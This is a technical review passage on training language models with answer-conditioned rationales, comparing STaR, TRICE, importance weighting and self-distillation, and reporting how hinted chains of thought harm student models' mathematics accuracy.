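Joshi and colleagues then tested whether readers could apply a StrategyQA rationale to a new question. One rationale gives the area of the Moscow Kremlin as 68 acres and that of Disneyland as 85, to explain why the Kremlin would fit inside the park. They used three kinds of new question:

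- A rephrased question asks the same thing in other words.
- A counterfactual question uses the same reasoning but has the opposite answer, such as whether the Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland.
- A similar-reasoning question applies some of the reasoning elsewhere. For example, a rationale about why fruits rich in vitamin C can be unhealthy also helps with a question about oranges.

People answered each new question before and after reading the rationale for the original one. Useful rationales improved their answers, while rationales in the "not useful" group often made them worse. The dataset's own reference rationales helped most. The result for rephrased questions is close to circular, because the researchers had sorted the rationales by their effect on nearly the same question. Questions that require similar reasoning are a better test of whether readers learned something they could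 reuse. On these, useful rationales helped more than those in the "unsure" group, which had done about as well or better on the easier kinds of question.

A model's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether its rationales were useful. T5-Large answered 67% of StrategyQA questions correctly, compared with GPT-3's 60%, but 44% of its rationales were not useful, compared with 26% of GPT-3's. One likely reason is that a rationale written to justify the model's own answer will support the wrong conclusion when that answer is wrong.

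Joshi and colleagues tried to improve T5-Large by rewarding it for rationales that helped another language model answer the new questions. The share of useful rationales rose from 15% to 17%, and the share that were not useful fell from 44% to 40%. T5-Large's accuracy fell by two points.

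## Three distributions of rationales, and what the student cannot see

A language model assigns a probability to every text it might write, so when a model writes the training rationales, we can state precisely how showing it the answer changes the probability of each rationale. We can also distinguish mathematically between keeping rationales that happened to reach the right answer and writing rationales to fit an answer already given, although the two practices look alike in a finished dataset.

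### Selecting by the answer and writing towards it

Let *x* be a question, *r* a rationale and *y* the recorded answer. Three probability distributions over rationales matter here.

- The answer-blind distribution, *p*(*r* | *x*), gives the probability that the model writes *r* when it has only the question.
- The posterior, *p*(*r* | *x*, *y*), gives the probability that the model wrote *r*, if it had only the question and its answer turned out to be *y*.
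- The hinted writer's distribution, *q*(*r* | *x*, *y*), gives the probability that the model writes *r* when the prompt contains *y* and asks for reasoning that leads to it.

Bayes' rule determines the posterior:

*p*(*r* | *x*, *y*) = *p*(*r* | *x*) *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*) / *p*(*y* | *x*),

where *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*) is the probability that the rationale leads to *y*, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the model's overall chance of answering *y* without a hint. No such rule determines *q*. It depends on how the model happens to respond to the hint, and it can change with the wording of the prompt.

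Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, show why the posterior matters for training. Their method, TRICE, tries to make the right answer more probable, whichever rationale leads to it. That probability is

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*r* | *x*) *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*),

where Σ adds up the terms for every possible rationale. Zelikman and colleagues had described the model in STaR in the same way. Phan and colleagues assume that the rationale fixes the answer, for example by ending with "The answer is (a)", so *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*) is always 1 or 0 and training cannot change it.

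The gradient of a quantity *f*, written ∇*f*, is the direction in which changing the model's parameters increases *f* fastest. When *f* is positive, ∇ log *f* = ∇*f* / *f*, so the gradient of log *p*(*y* | *x*) follows in three steps.

1. Apply the rule to the answer: ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*) ∇*p*(*r* | *x*) / *p*(*y* | *x*).
2. Apply it to each rationale: ∇*p*(*r* | *x*) = *p*(*r* | *x*) ∇ log *p*(*r* | *x*).
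3. Put the second expression into the first. Each ∇ log *p*(*r* | *x*) is now multiplied by *p*(*r* | *x*) *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*) / *p*(*y* | *x*), which is the posterior.

The result is

∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*r* | *x*, *y*) ∇ log *p*(*r* | *x*).

Fine-tuning on a rationale moves the model in the direction ∇ log *p*(*r* | *x*). To make the right answer more likely, a developer should therefore fine-tune on rationales drawn from the posterior.

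Those rationales are easy to obtain if the model sometimes succeeds. Suppose it attempts the question repeatedly without seeing the answer, and a keep-correct filter discards the failures. The model samples each rationale that reaches *y* with probability *p*(*r* | *x*), and dividing by the share of attempts kept, *p*(*y* | *x*), gives the posterior exactly. Selecting by the answer is sound in this sense, as long as the attempts come from the current version of the model and easy questions get no extra weight.

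Not every selected rationale is good. In one of Phan and colleagues' puzzles, loquats are the cheapest fruit on a stand and plums cost less than apples. Their trained model wrote that apples cost more than plums "but less than loquat", which is false, and still chose the right option. That rationale belongs to the posterior as much as a valid one would.

A hinted writer draws from *q* instead, and its rationales may follow the posterior closely or hardly at all. Some papers use notation that obscures this. Lee and colleagues write the hinted writer's distribution as *P*(*c* | *q*, *a*(*q*)), where *c* is the chain of thought, *q* is now the question and *a*(*q*) is its answer. Peng and colleagues write it as *P*(*R* | *Q*, *A*). Both expressions would normally mean the posterior. Lee and colleagues object that training on draws from *P*(*c* | *q*, *a*(*q*)) teaches a distribution the student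 cannot follow without the answer. This objection makes sense only as a claim about the hinted writer, because read literally it would also rule out the answer-blind chains they recommend, which their filter turns into draws from the posterior.

### An invented example

When a model attempts a question many times without seeing the answer, some of its rationales are derivations, which work the answer out, and others are answer-first rationales, which state an answer and then defend it. The remaining attempts produce nothing useful.

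| | Derivation | Answer first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answer-blind attempts | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Success rate | 90% | 20% | 0% |
| Correct attempts, as a share of all attempts | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| Share of the correct answer-blind rationales | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Share of a hinted writer's rationales | 30% | 70% | 0% |

All the hinted writer's rationales end in the correct answer, so a keep-correct filter passes them all. One student now learns to write the two kinds in the answer-blind proportions, and another learns the hinted proportions. On new questions nobody gives them the answer, so assume that each kind succeeds as often as it did for the answer-blind model. Their accuracies are

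0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83%

and

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41%.

Both students learned only from correct rationales, so the difference between them comes entirely from the mixture of rationales. The example exaggerates the shift towards early answers that Lee and colleagues measured. It also assumes that students learn as much from a hinted derivation as from an answer-blind one, and that they stop making unproductive attempts.

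The damage need not be permanent, because keeping only correct attempts made without the answer favours methods that work without it, even in a student that started badly. If each student attempted more questions without hints and trained on its own correct attempts, derivations would make up 98% of the first student's new training set and 66% of the second's. Their accuracies would rise to 88% and 66%, respectively.

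### Correcting the mixture with weights

A developer may still want a writer that has seen the answer, because attempts at a hard question without it may almost never succeed. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) adds that sound reasoning produced without seeing the answer can go unrewarded because it expresses the answer differently from the recorded one.

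In principle, importance weights can turn the hinted writer's mixture back into the posterior. Each rationale counts in training according to

*w*(*r*) = *p*(*r* | *x*) *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*) / *q*(*r* | *x*, *y*).

In the example, a derivation gets a weight of 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6 and an answer-first rationale gets 0.02 / 0.70, or about 0.029. Multiplying the weights by the hinted shares gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.7 × 0.029 ≈ 0.02, which is the 90/10 mixture again. Weighting can restore the proportions only of the kinds of rationale the hinted writer produces, so it couldn't recover derivations if the writer never wrote any.

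The sums are this simple because the example has only two kinds of rationale with known frequencies. Nobody can add up the probabilities of all the derivations a real model might write, so a developer has to weight each text separately. To do that, the developer needs the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) with and without the hint, and the provider of a closed model may not reveal these probabilities. Dividing each token's probability without the hint by its probability with the hint gives a ratio, and the text's weight is the product of these ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% less likely without the hint, the weight is about 0.00004.

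Small differences therefore add up to enormous ones, and a few rare texts with very large weights can dominate the average. According to *VESPO* (2026), the variance of these weights grows exponentially with the length of the text. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the usual compromise of weighting each token by its own ratio. The result is much less noisy but biased, because each token's ratio leaves out how the hint changed the text before it.

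Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that accurate weighting takes about exp(*D*) samples in a fairly general setting. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average of log(posterior probability / hinted probability) over rationales drawn from the posterior. If the divergence averages 0.01 per token, then *D* is 10 for a text of 1,000 tokens, and a single question needs about 22,000 hinted rationales. At 0.02 per token, it needs about 485 million.

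Before settling on TRICE, Phan and colleagues trained a hinted writer and an answer-blind model together, using weighted rationales. The rationales sometimes shrank until they were empty. Each rationale's weight was the product of its token ratios, and most of these were below one, so shorter rationales usually got higher weights.

Careful tuning sometimes prevented the shrinking, but then the hinted writer learned to reason as though it had no hint and insert the correct answer at the end. In one problem, someone buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. The hinted writer calculated a loss of $10,000 and then gave 70,000 as its answer. A keep-correct filter would accept this rationale, although its reasoning leads to a different answer. In one run, the divergence between the hinted and answer-blind texts was about 0.61 up to the final-answer section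 and 42.5 within it.

Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, report better results with weights in reinforcement learning, where a model makes several attempts at a problem and training favours the successful ones. The model learns nothing if every attempt fails, so they add a hint and weight each attempt by how likely it would have been without the hint. They prove that the average weight of the successful hinted attempts is the success rate without the hint divided by the success rate with it, which is 0.2 / 1 = 0.2 in the invented example.

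Their example is a proof that |*a* · *b*| ≤ ‖*a*‖‖*b*‖ for any two vectors. The proof gets nearly full weight if the hint only suggests starting from ‖*a* − *b*‖² ≥ 0 and the model does the rest, but very little if the hint outlines the whole argument and the model copies it. The method scored 3.9 percentage points higher on average than the same training without hints. With models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, competing methods that used hints without this correction did worse than training without hints. The proofs about the method concern weights for whole responses, but the training uses token ratios and caps them, so the correction is only approximate.

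Another approach is to penalise the hinted writer for straying. For any *q*,

log *p*(*y* | *x*) ≥ (average of log *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*) under *q*) − KL(*q* ‖ *p*(*r* | *x*)),

where KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Raising the right-hand side rewards rationales that lead to the answer and penalises text that the model would be unlikely to write from the question alone. The two sides are equal only when *q* is the posterior.

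*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) likewise treats its hinted writer as an approximation to the posterior. Its prompt contains the correct solution and an instruction to "methodically reverse-engineer the logical steps", including "error correction". A model could follow this instruction by inventing mistakes it would never have made, so the prompt alone does not ensure a good approximation. STaR's hinted step has neither weights nor a penalty.

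### How TRICE samples from the posterior

TRICE avoids weights by letting answer-blind successes gradually replace hinted rationales.

1. Store one rationale for each training question. It may come from a hinted writer.
2. Pick a small batch of questions and have the current model write a new answer-blind rationale for each.
3. If the new rationale reaches the right answer, store it in place of the old one. Otherwise keep the old one.
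4. Adjust the model to make the stored correct rationales more likely, skipping any question that has none.
5. Repeat with another batch.

A question with a success rate of *p*(*y* | *x*) gets a new rationale once every 1 / *p*(*y* | *x*) attempts, on average. At the invented model's 20% success rate, a hinted rationale would last about five attempts. On a question the model almost never solves, a hinted rationale could last for the whole of training, so the method depends most on the hint for the questions the model is least able to solve.

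A refinement also trains on incorrect attempts, making the model less likely to write a new rationale that fails. When a new rationale succeeds on questions like those the model already handles well, the adjustment is smaller. These changes reduce the noise in training without changing its average direction.

Phan and colleagues compared TRICE with their own version of STaR on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 reasoning tasks, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also tested rejection sampling, which draws four rationales per question without showing the model the answer, then trains on those that reach the correct answer. Every method adjusted only a short block of numbers placed before the question and left the language model itself unchanged. The table gives accuracy on test questions.

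| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6% | 77.9% |
| TRICE, correct attempts only | 67.8% | 72.8% |
| TRICE, also using incorrect attempts | 72.8% | 74.7% |

TRICE beat STaR on both BIG-Bench Hard and GSM8K, though plain rejection sampling beat both methods on GSM8K. By the end, TRICE had found correct rationales for nearly 99% of the training questions on each benchmark, while STaR had found them for 91.6% on BIG-Bench Hard and 80.2% on GSM8K.

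The comparison does not isolate the effect of the hint, because the methods differ in other ways. STaR always takes the model's most likely next token, so it sees less variety. It also trains many times on one set of rationales before writing new ones, and Phan and colleagues found that the model memorised them and then wrote the same ones again. In addition, STaR's filter aims to raise *p*(*y* | *x*) rather than its logarithm. Since

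∇*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *x*) ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*),

a question the model solves 1% of the time gets a fiftieth of the weight of one it solves half the time.

The way TRICE was started gives more direct evidence about the hint. On BIG-Bench Hard, its first stored rationales came from a writer given the hint. On GSM8K, Phan and colleagues found that starting with hinted rationales slowed training and worsened the results, so they started with answer-blind ones. They give no figures, but the finding suggests that hinted rationales can do harm even when the method is designed to replace them.

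### When the teacher sees more than the student

Even a teacher that always acts well can be a bad one to copy if it relies on information the student lacks. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in agents that learn by copying a teacher, in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, and called the resulting difference in behaviour the imitation gap.

In their Poisoned Doors example, an agent may open one door. With four doors, the game works as follows. The first door always pays 1, but it has a long code that the agent must discover by trial and error. One of the other three pays 2 and the remaining two cost 2 each, and the good door changes at random from game to game. A teacher that can see the prize opens the right door and always earns 2. A student that cannot see it learns only that the teacher opens each of the three doors equally often. It picks one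 at random and earns

(1/3) × 2 + (2/3) × (−2) = −2/3

on average, when it could have earned 1 by learning the code. Practice afterwards may not help much, because the student has learned to ignore the first door and would have to stumble on the code by chance.

Weihs and colleagues prove that if a student can learn any rule based on what it sees, and imitates perfectly, it will match the teacher's average behaviour over everything hidden from the student. In experiments where an agent had to find a goal visible only from nearby, students learned better from teachers whose view was closer to their own.

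The question about where Billy waited for his wife has the same structure. Suppose a dataset contains many such questions, half labelled "train station" and half "airport", and nothing in the questions indicates which label is correct. A student trained on the hinted writer's rationales learns to give a sensible reason for each place half the time, and its answers are right only by chance.

Keeping only the rationales that reach the correct answer does not solve this problem. A writer who cannot see the answer will sometimes guess it correctly, and the rationales for those guesses would look much the same to the student as rationales written to fit a known answer. Hiding the label from the writer helps when there is something in the question to work out.

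### The information no student can recover

The same problem appears in on-policy self-distillation, in which a student generates its own attempt and a teacher assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each step. The teacher is a copy of the student with a reference solution in its prompt. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) describes it as "no stronger than the student, only better informed". Training pushes the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

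Let *h* be the hidden information and *s* the text so far. Averaging the teacher's probabilities over the possible values of *h* gives the averaged teacher, which is the best that a student without *h* can imitate. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, prove that

average loss = KL(averaged teacher ‖ student) + *I*(next token; *h* | *x*, *s*).

The student can reduce the first term to zero by matching the averaged teacher. The second term is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing *h* helps predict the teacher's next token, given the question and the text so far. It does not depend on the student, so more training or capacity cannot remove it. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, take this as a reason not to make the student match the teacher everywhere.

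In the invented set of Billy questions, the teacher names either the station or the airport with certainty, depending on the label. The averaged teacher gives each a probability of one half, and a student that does the same still has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, at that word. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves the related result that the best student is at least as uncertain as the teacher is on average. Imitating a confident teacher can therefore make a student less confident.

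But the size of the term does not measure how much harm it does. Suppose a geometry problem has two good solutions, one using coordinates and one using similar triangles, and the reference solution is equally likely to use either. The teacher starts with whichever method the reference uses, so the mutual information at that point is again log 2. Yet a student that picks a method at random can solve the problem every time. In Poisoned Doors, by contrast, averaging is harmful because the average of the teacher's good choices is a bad choice.

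Yang and colleagues give another reason to expect harm. The mutual-information term does not depend on the student, so it does not affect the average direction of training. But each example pulls the student towards its own *h*. These pulls cancel on average, but they need not cancel within each small batch used in training.

Early in training, the pull towards the averaged teacher is stronger and the student improves. Once the student is close to the averaged teacher, the pulls towards particular values of *h* dominate, and it begins to memorise which hidden information goes with which question. In their experiments, accuracy did peak early and then decline. Memorising lets a student lower its loss on a finite training set below the supposed minimum, but it does not help on unseen cases, where that minimum still holds.

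### A perfect teacher and an unchanged student

*PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) constructs a case in which a student learns nothing from a teacher that always succeeds. The task is to write *T* binary digits that are all the same. The student chooses each digit by a fair coin toss, so it succeeds with probability 2 / 2^*T*, or about 0.2% for ten digits.

The teacher has seen the student's whole attempt, including its last digit. The teacher writes that digit in every position and always succeeds. During training, it recommends the same digit after each part of the student's attempt. But the last digit was a separate coin toss, so nothing the student has written before it helps predict it. Averaged over both possibilities, the teacher recommends zero and one equally often. The student was already choosing them equally often, so perfect imitation leaves it unchanged.

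A teacher's success rate therefore doesn't guarantee that its student will succeed. But the example depends on how the student is taught. If the student trained on strings the teacher had written, such as 0000000000 and 1111111111, it would learn to choose the first digit at random and then repeat it, and it would succeed every time. The first digit reveals the hidden information, so the student can see everything it needs from then on. STaR and similar methods train on the hinted writer's complete texts, so this counterexample does not apply to them directly. A student trained this way still has to choose the beginning by itself, which is harmless if either digit will work but can lead to failure if only one door is safe.

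Feng and colleagues also show when a teacher's advice survives averaging. Each possible next token gives the student some chance of eventual success if it writes that token and then continues as it normally would. If the teacher's recommendations raise this chance on average over the hidden information, imitating the averaged teacher raises it by the same amount. For example, a teacher that knows the sum of a column of figures might recommend starting from the right, whatever the sum is. Averaging preserves that advice but removes advice to write down the sum at once.

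### When the gap closes

The mutual information is zero if the teacher's next token does not depend on *h*. It is also zero if the student can reconstruct the relevant part of *h* from the question and the text so far, as a student that has learned about blotters can for the fountain-pen question. Weihs and colleagues base a training rule on this zero-information condition. A helper model predicts the teacher's actions from the student's inputs. Where its predictions are accurate, the student imitates the teacher. Elsewhere, the student learns mainly from rewards.

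Mathematics is harder to classify. The answer to a well-posed problem follows from the question, so a student with unlimited ability could work it out, and the answer alone would create no gap. Yang and colleagues argue that the gap is still positive because a question has many valid solutions, and the student is uncertain about the reference solution even if the dataset contains only one. This is reasonable for a real student, which may know everything needed to work out an answer but not have worked it out yet.

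The gap for such a student depends on where the answer appears in the rationale. A sentence stating the answer is easy to reproduce after a complete derivation, because the student can read the answer off its own working. If that sentence comes first, the student has to guess or recall the answer before working it out.

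## Experiments that show a model the answer

Showing a model the answer can change which rationales its student learns from, but only experiments can measure the effect on new cases. STaR produced gains, while Lee and colleagues measured losses. The results differ partly because the two studies used different baselines, but their models also differed greatly in ability.

### How STaR uses the answer

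Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, and trained it in rounds.

1. Show the model a few worked examples and a training question, and have it write a rationale and an answer.
2. Keep the rationale if the answer is correct.
3. If the answer is wrong, have the model try again with the correct one marked, as in the grocery-cart prompt, and apply the same filter.
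4. Fine-tune the original GPT-J on all the rationales kept in this round.
5. Use the fine-tuned model as the writer in the next round, and stop when accuracy no longer improves.

The hint made the most visible difference on addition problems, where the rationale is a scratchpad with one line for each pair of digits, showing the sum so far and the carry. GPT-J began with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit sums and reached 32% after one round with hints. It learned several lengths at once with hints, whereas without them it generally had to master sums of one length before it improved on the next.

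After 16 rounds, STaR reached 89.5% accuracy on sums of up to five digits, while a model trained on 10,000 sums without rationales reached 76.3%. When Zelikman and colleagues later added longer sums to the training data, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, though it had trained on none of that length. Label-conditioned rationales can therefore help a model generalise beyond its training data, at least when the format is so rigid that knowing the answer hardly changes the working.

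The results were less clear for CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy on held-out questions and the share of training questions each model learned from.

| Training | CommonsenseQA accuracy | Questions used | GSM8K accuracy | Problems used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 60.0% | 100% | 5.8% | 100% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 69.7% | 10.1% | 25.0% |
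| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 86.7% | 10.7% | 28.7% |

The GSM8K result provides almost no evidence about the effect of hints. Hints supplied rationales for only 0.5% of the training problems, or about 37, and the gain was about eight more correct answers on the 1,319 test problems. The version with hints also ran for ten more rounds.

On CommonsenseQA, the hints may have helped simply by letting the model train on more questions. In the final round, 78.2% of the training questions had a rationale the model wrote without a hint, and another 8.5% had a hinted one. Hinted rationales therefore made up about a tenth of the training data. The model also solved more questions unaided than the version that never used hints. The gain also depended on other training choices. When Zelikman and colleagues left the worked examples out of the fine-tuning text, hints raised accuracy by nine points, from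 60.9% to 69.9%.

A fairer test of the hint would compare hinted and answer-blind rationales for the same hard questions. Zelikman and colleagues tried to get more correct answers without the hint by making GPT-J's writing more random, so that repeated attempts would differ. The resulting models were consistently worse than those trained with neither hints nor extra randomness. More attempts reached the right answer through bad reasoning, and the scratchpads eventually became meaningless.

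### Right answers with bad reasons

Zelikman and colleagues also collected rationales that reached the recorded answer by poor reasoning. All of these would pass a keep-correct filter.

| Their name for the error | Question | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Question implies answer | What might someone get from learning about science? | Learning about science would increase knowledge, so the answer is "increased knowledge" |
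| Begging the question | A singer's foot gets caught on a wire. What small thing did he have? | The answer must be something that would make him stumble, so it is "stumble" |
| Red herring | A squirrel ran to its home. Where is the small dog likely to be barking? | Squirrels are not small dogs, so the answer is "tree" |
| Hint short-cutting | Where did Billy wait for his wife to arrive from France? | People can wait for flights at an airport, so the answer is "train station" |

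In the Billy rationale, the reasoning supports one option but the final answer is another. The rationale comes from experiments in which Zelikman and colleagues left the hints in some training examples so that the model would not forget how to use them. The model apparently learned that the final answer always matches the hint, regardless of the reasoning before it.

The other errors can occur without a hint, because GPT-J was a weak reasoner either way. Zelikman and colleagues also published ten randomly chosen rationales that GPT-J wrote with hints before any fine-tuning. Three of them give no reason. For example, asked what would easily hide a snake, the model restated the question and answered "thick forest". Another rationale explains why a courthouse is in the centre of town by discussing capital cities, one of the wrong options. But Zelikman and colleagues judged these rationales to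 be about as good as those GPT-J wrote without hints.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, reached a different conclusion with Google's larger PaLM 2 models. They sampled many solutions to each mathematics or coding problem without showing the model the answer, then fine-tuned on the correct ones. They left out STaR's hints because, in preliminary experiments, hints led to substantially more solutions with a correct answer and incorrect reasoning, though they give no figures. Zelikman and colleagues had reported the same problem with random sampling. Which method produces more bad reasoning probably depends on the model, because a model that can often solve a problem relies less on luck to reach the correct answer.

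A more recent study, *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* (2026), checked hinted rationales step by step. It used two benchmarks, HotpotQA/R4C and MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts and come with reference reasoning. For example, a question might ask where a film's director was born, so a good rationale has to identify both the director and the birthplace.

Each model first answered the questions without help, then explained the correct answers. Its explanations often failed to match the reference reasoning, even for questions it had answered correctly by itself. The faulty explanations commonly left out key facts, reasoned incorrectly or added irrelevant steps. Supplying the supporting evidence along with the answer helped substantially on HotpotQA/R4C, but the benefit was smaller and less consistent on MuSiQue.

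A developer therefore cannot assume that a model that can find an answer will explain it well. A rationale that differs from the reference is not always wrong, though, because some questions have more than one sound explanation. The study also evaluated the rationales, not student models trained on them.

### Changing only the prompt

Lee and colleagues measured what happens to the students. In their main experiment, the writer and both students were copies of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight reasoning model with eight billion parameters.

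1. Have the model attempt each mathematics problem twice without the answer.
2. Have it write two more chains of thought for each problem, this time with the correct answer in the prompt and a request for reasoning that arrives at it.
3. Keep the first correct chain of each kind, and drop any problem that does not have both. This left 935 problems.
4. Fine-tune one copy of the model on the answer-blind chains and another on the hinted chains, using the same settings.
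5. Test both on new problems without showing them any answers.

Step 3 makes the comparison fair, but it also removes every problem that the model could not solve without the answer, and those are the problems for which STaR uses a hint. The experiment therefore measures the harm from a hint only on problems where the developer did not need one.

The table shows average accuracy over three training runs. AIME is a difficult American mathematics competition, and Minerva contains university-level science and mathematics problems.

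| Test | Answer-blind chains | Hinted chains | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Minerva | 48.7% | 38.5% | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024–2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |

The loss mostly grew with difficulty. Within MATH-500, it was zero on the easiest of the five levels, about 14 and 15 points on the next two, and about 21 and 19 points on the hardest two. Minerva is an exception, since both students scored lower on it than on AIME but the gap between them was smaller. The AIME test has only 60 problems, so its loss amounts to about 16 problems, but it was nearly the same in all three runs.

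Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before any of this training. Training on the answer-blind chains therefore brought no measurable improvement, while training on the hinted chains took away an ability the model already had. With 935 examples in batches of 48, training consisted of only about 20 updates to the model's parameters. Such short training is more likely to have changed how the model approaches a problem than to have erased its knowledge of mathematics.

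### What does the harm

Hinted chains differ from answer-blind ones in several ways, and Lee and colleagues tested some of these differences separately, including length. The hinted chain was shorter for 732 of the 935 problems, by about 5,800 characters on average. Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind chain to the length of the matching hinted chain, kept the correct answer at the end and trained another student on these chains. That student scored 95.0%, so shorter chains were not the cause.

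They also kept the answer in the writer's prompt but changed the instruction that came with it.

| Writer's prompt | Student's accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Answer shown, with a request for reasoning that arrives at it | 78.9% |
| Answer shown, with an instruction to derive it from scratch and reveal it only at the end | 90.7% |
| Answer shown, with a neutral instruction ("final-check") | 93.7% |
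| Answer shown, with another neutral instruction ("out-of-band") | 94.3% |
| Answer not shown | 95.1% |

Most of the harm therefore came from asking the writer to work towards the answer rather than from showing it the answer. The derive-first instruction recovered about 12 of the 16 points. Showing the answer with a neutral instruction seems to lower the student's score by about one point, or perhaps two. Lee and colleagues trained the students for the neutral instructions with slightly different memory settings. An answer-blind student trained with those settings scored 96.2% in a single run.

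The four prompts that include an answer all contain the same information, but the students they produced differed by up to 15 points, which shows how much the wording of a hint can matter.

The remaining tests concern where the answer appears in a chain. Lee and colleagues call a chain answer-first if the correct answer appears within the first 20% of its reasoning. They split the hinted chains into 438 that were answer-first and 497 that were not, and trained a student on each group. To control for possible differences between the problems in the two groups, they trained two more students on the answer-blind chains for the same problems.

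| Training problems | Answer-blind chains | Hinted chains | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 438 whose hinted chain is answer-first | 94.0% | 64.2% | 29.8 |
| 497 whose hinted chain is not | 94.8% | 86.2% | 8.6 |

These figures come from one training run, in which the two losses differ by 21.2 points, but the average difference over three runs was 16.9. A developer who already has hinted chains could therefore avoid much, but not all, of the damage by discarding the answer-first ones.

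Lee and colleagues then deleted the line where the answer first appears in each of the 438 answer-first chains. The typical cut was about 300 characters, or 1.4% of the chain. A student trained on what remained scored 88.8%, recovering 24.6 of the 29.8 lost points.

Lee and colleagues describe these chains as rationalisations that work towards a known answer instead of deriving it. The deletion test only partly fits that description. If the chains taught the student almost nothing except how to rationalise, removing one line should not have repaired them so well. Most of the text apparently contains usable reasoning, which the student learns to bypass when the answer is present.

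An early answer is not always harmful. Among the answer-blind chains for those 438 problems, 48.9% were also answer-first, yet the student trained on them scored 94.0%. One possible explanation is that hinted chains give the answer much sooner. Across all 935 problems, the answer appeared within the first 5% of the reasoning in 41.9% of hinted chains, compared with 13.3% of answer-blind ones. An answer-blind writer that reaches an answer after a tenth of its chain may have worked it out by then and spent the rest checking. A student can imitate that process on a new problem, but it can't imitate copying a supplied answer, because new problems don't come with one.

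### Failing to derive and failing to finish

The student trained on hinted chains lost accuracy in two ways. On problems where both students gave a final answer, it was 9.5 points less accurate than the answer-blind student. It also gave no usable answer within the limit of about 32,000 tokens on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student, so unfinished attempts can explain at most about seven of the 16 lost points. Both failures were worse in the smaller Qwen3-4B, where the accuracy gap on finished problems was 21.1 points and 12.6% of attempts were unfinished.

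Tighter length limits widened the gap, which was largest at about 8,000 tokens and remained at 32,000. The student had learned from shorter chains but wrote longer ones, averaging about 17,900 characters on MATH-500 against 13,900 for the answer-blind student. Lee and colleagues think it had never learned to derive an unknown answer and so kept writing without settling on one. Their length test supports this, because training on equally short answer-blind chains did no harm.

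The student does seem to have picked up the habit of answering early, but its longer chains also make the effect look larger. Its chains were answer-first 12.2 percentage points more often than the answer-blind student's, but this measure covers the first fifth of each chain, which contains more text when the chain is longer. When Lee and colleagues instead counted answers within a fixed number of characters, on problems that both students and the original model had solved, the gap shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

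### Predicting the loss before training

If early answers cause much of the loss, models that respond to a hint by answering early should produce the most harmful training data. To test this, Lee and colleagues define the answer-first rate of a set of chains *C* as

AFR(*C*) = (number of chains in *C* with pos(*c*) < 0.2) / (number of chains in *C*),

where pos(*c*) is the position at which the correct answer first appears in the chain *c*, from 0 at the start of the reasoning to 1 at the end. They subtract the rate for a model's answer-blind chains from the rate for its hinted chains. For Qwen3-8B, the difference is 47.4 − 26.6 = 20.8 points. A developer can calculate it from a sample of chains without training a student.

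They repeated the main experiment with seven more models, each learning from its own chains.

| Model | Rise in answer-first rate | Before training | Answer-blind chains | Hinted chains | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 64.8% | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 92.6% | 89.6% | 59.8% | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 95.4% | 92.2% | 74.6% | 17.6 |
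| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.4% | 94.8% | 82.6% | 12.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 79.6% | 89.7% | 82.4% | 7.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 88.2% | 92.2% | 83.4% | 8.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 77.8% | 65.8% | 64.6% | 1.2 |

The correlation between the rise and the loss is 0.96. Fine-tuning harmed R1-Distill-Llama-8B whichever chains it learned from, but the hint did not make the model answer earlier and added almost no further loss.

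For four of the models, Lee and colleagues recorded a prediction before they knew the result. They predicted a loss of 17.4 points for Llama-Nemotron-8B and observed 17.6. All four predictions were slightly too low, and the largest error was 5.4 points, for Qwen3-1.7B.

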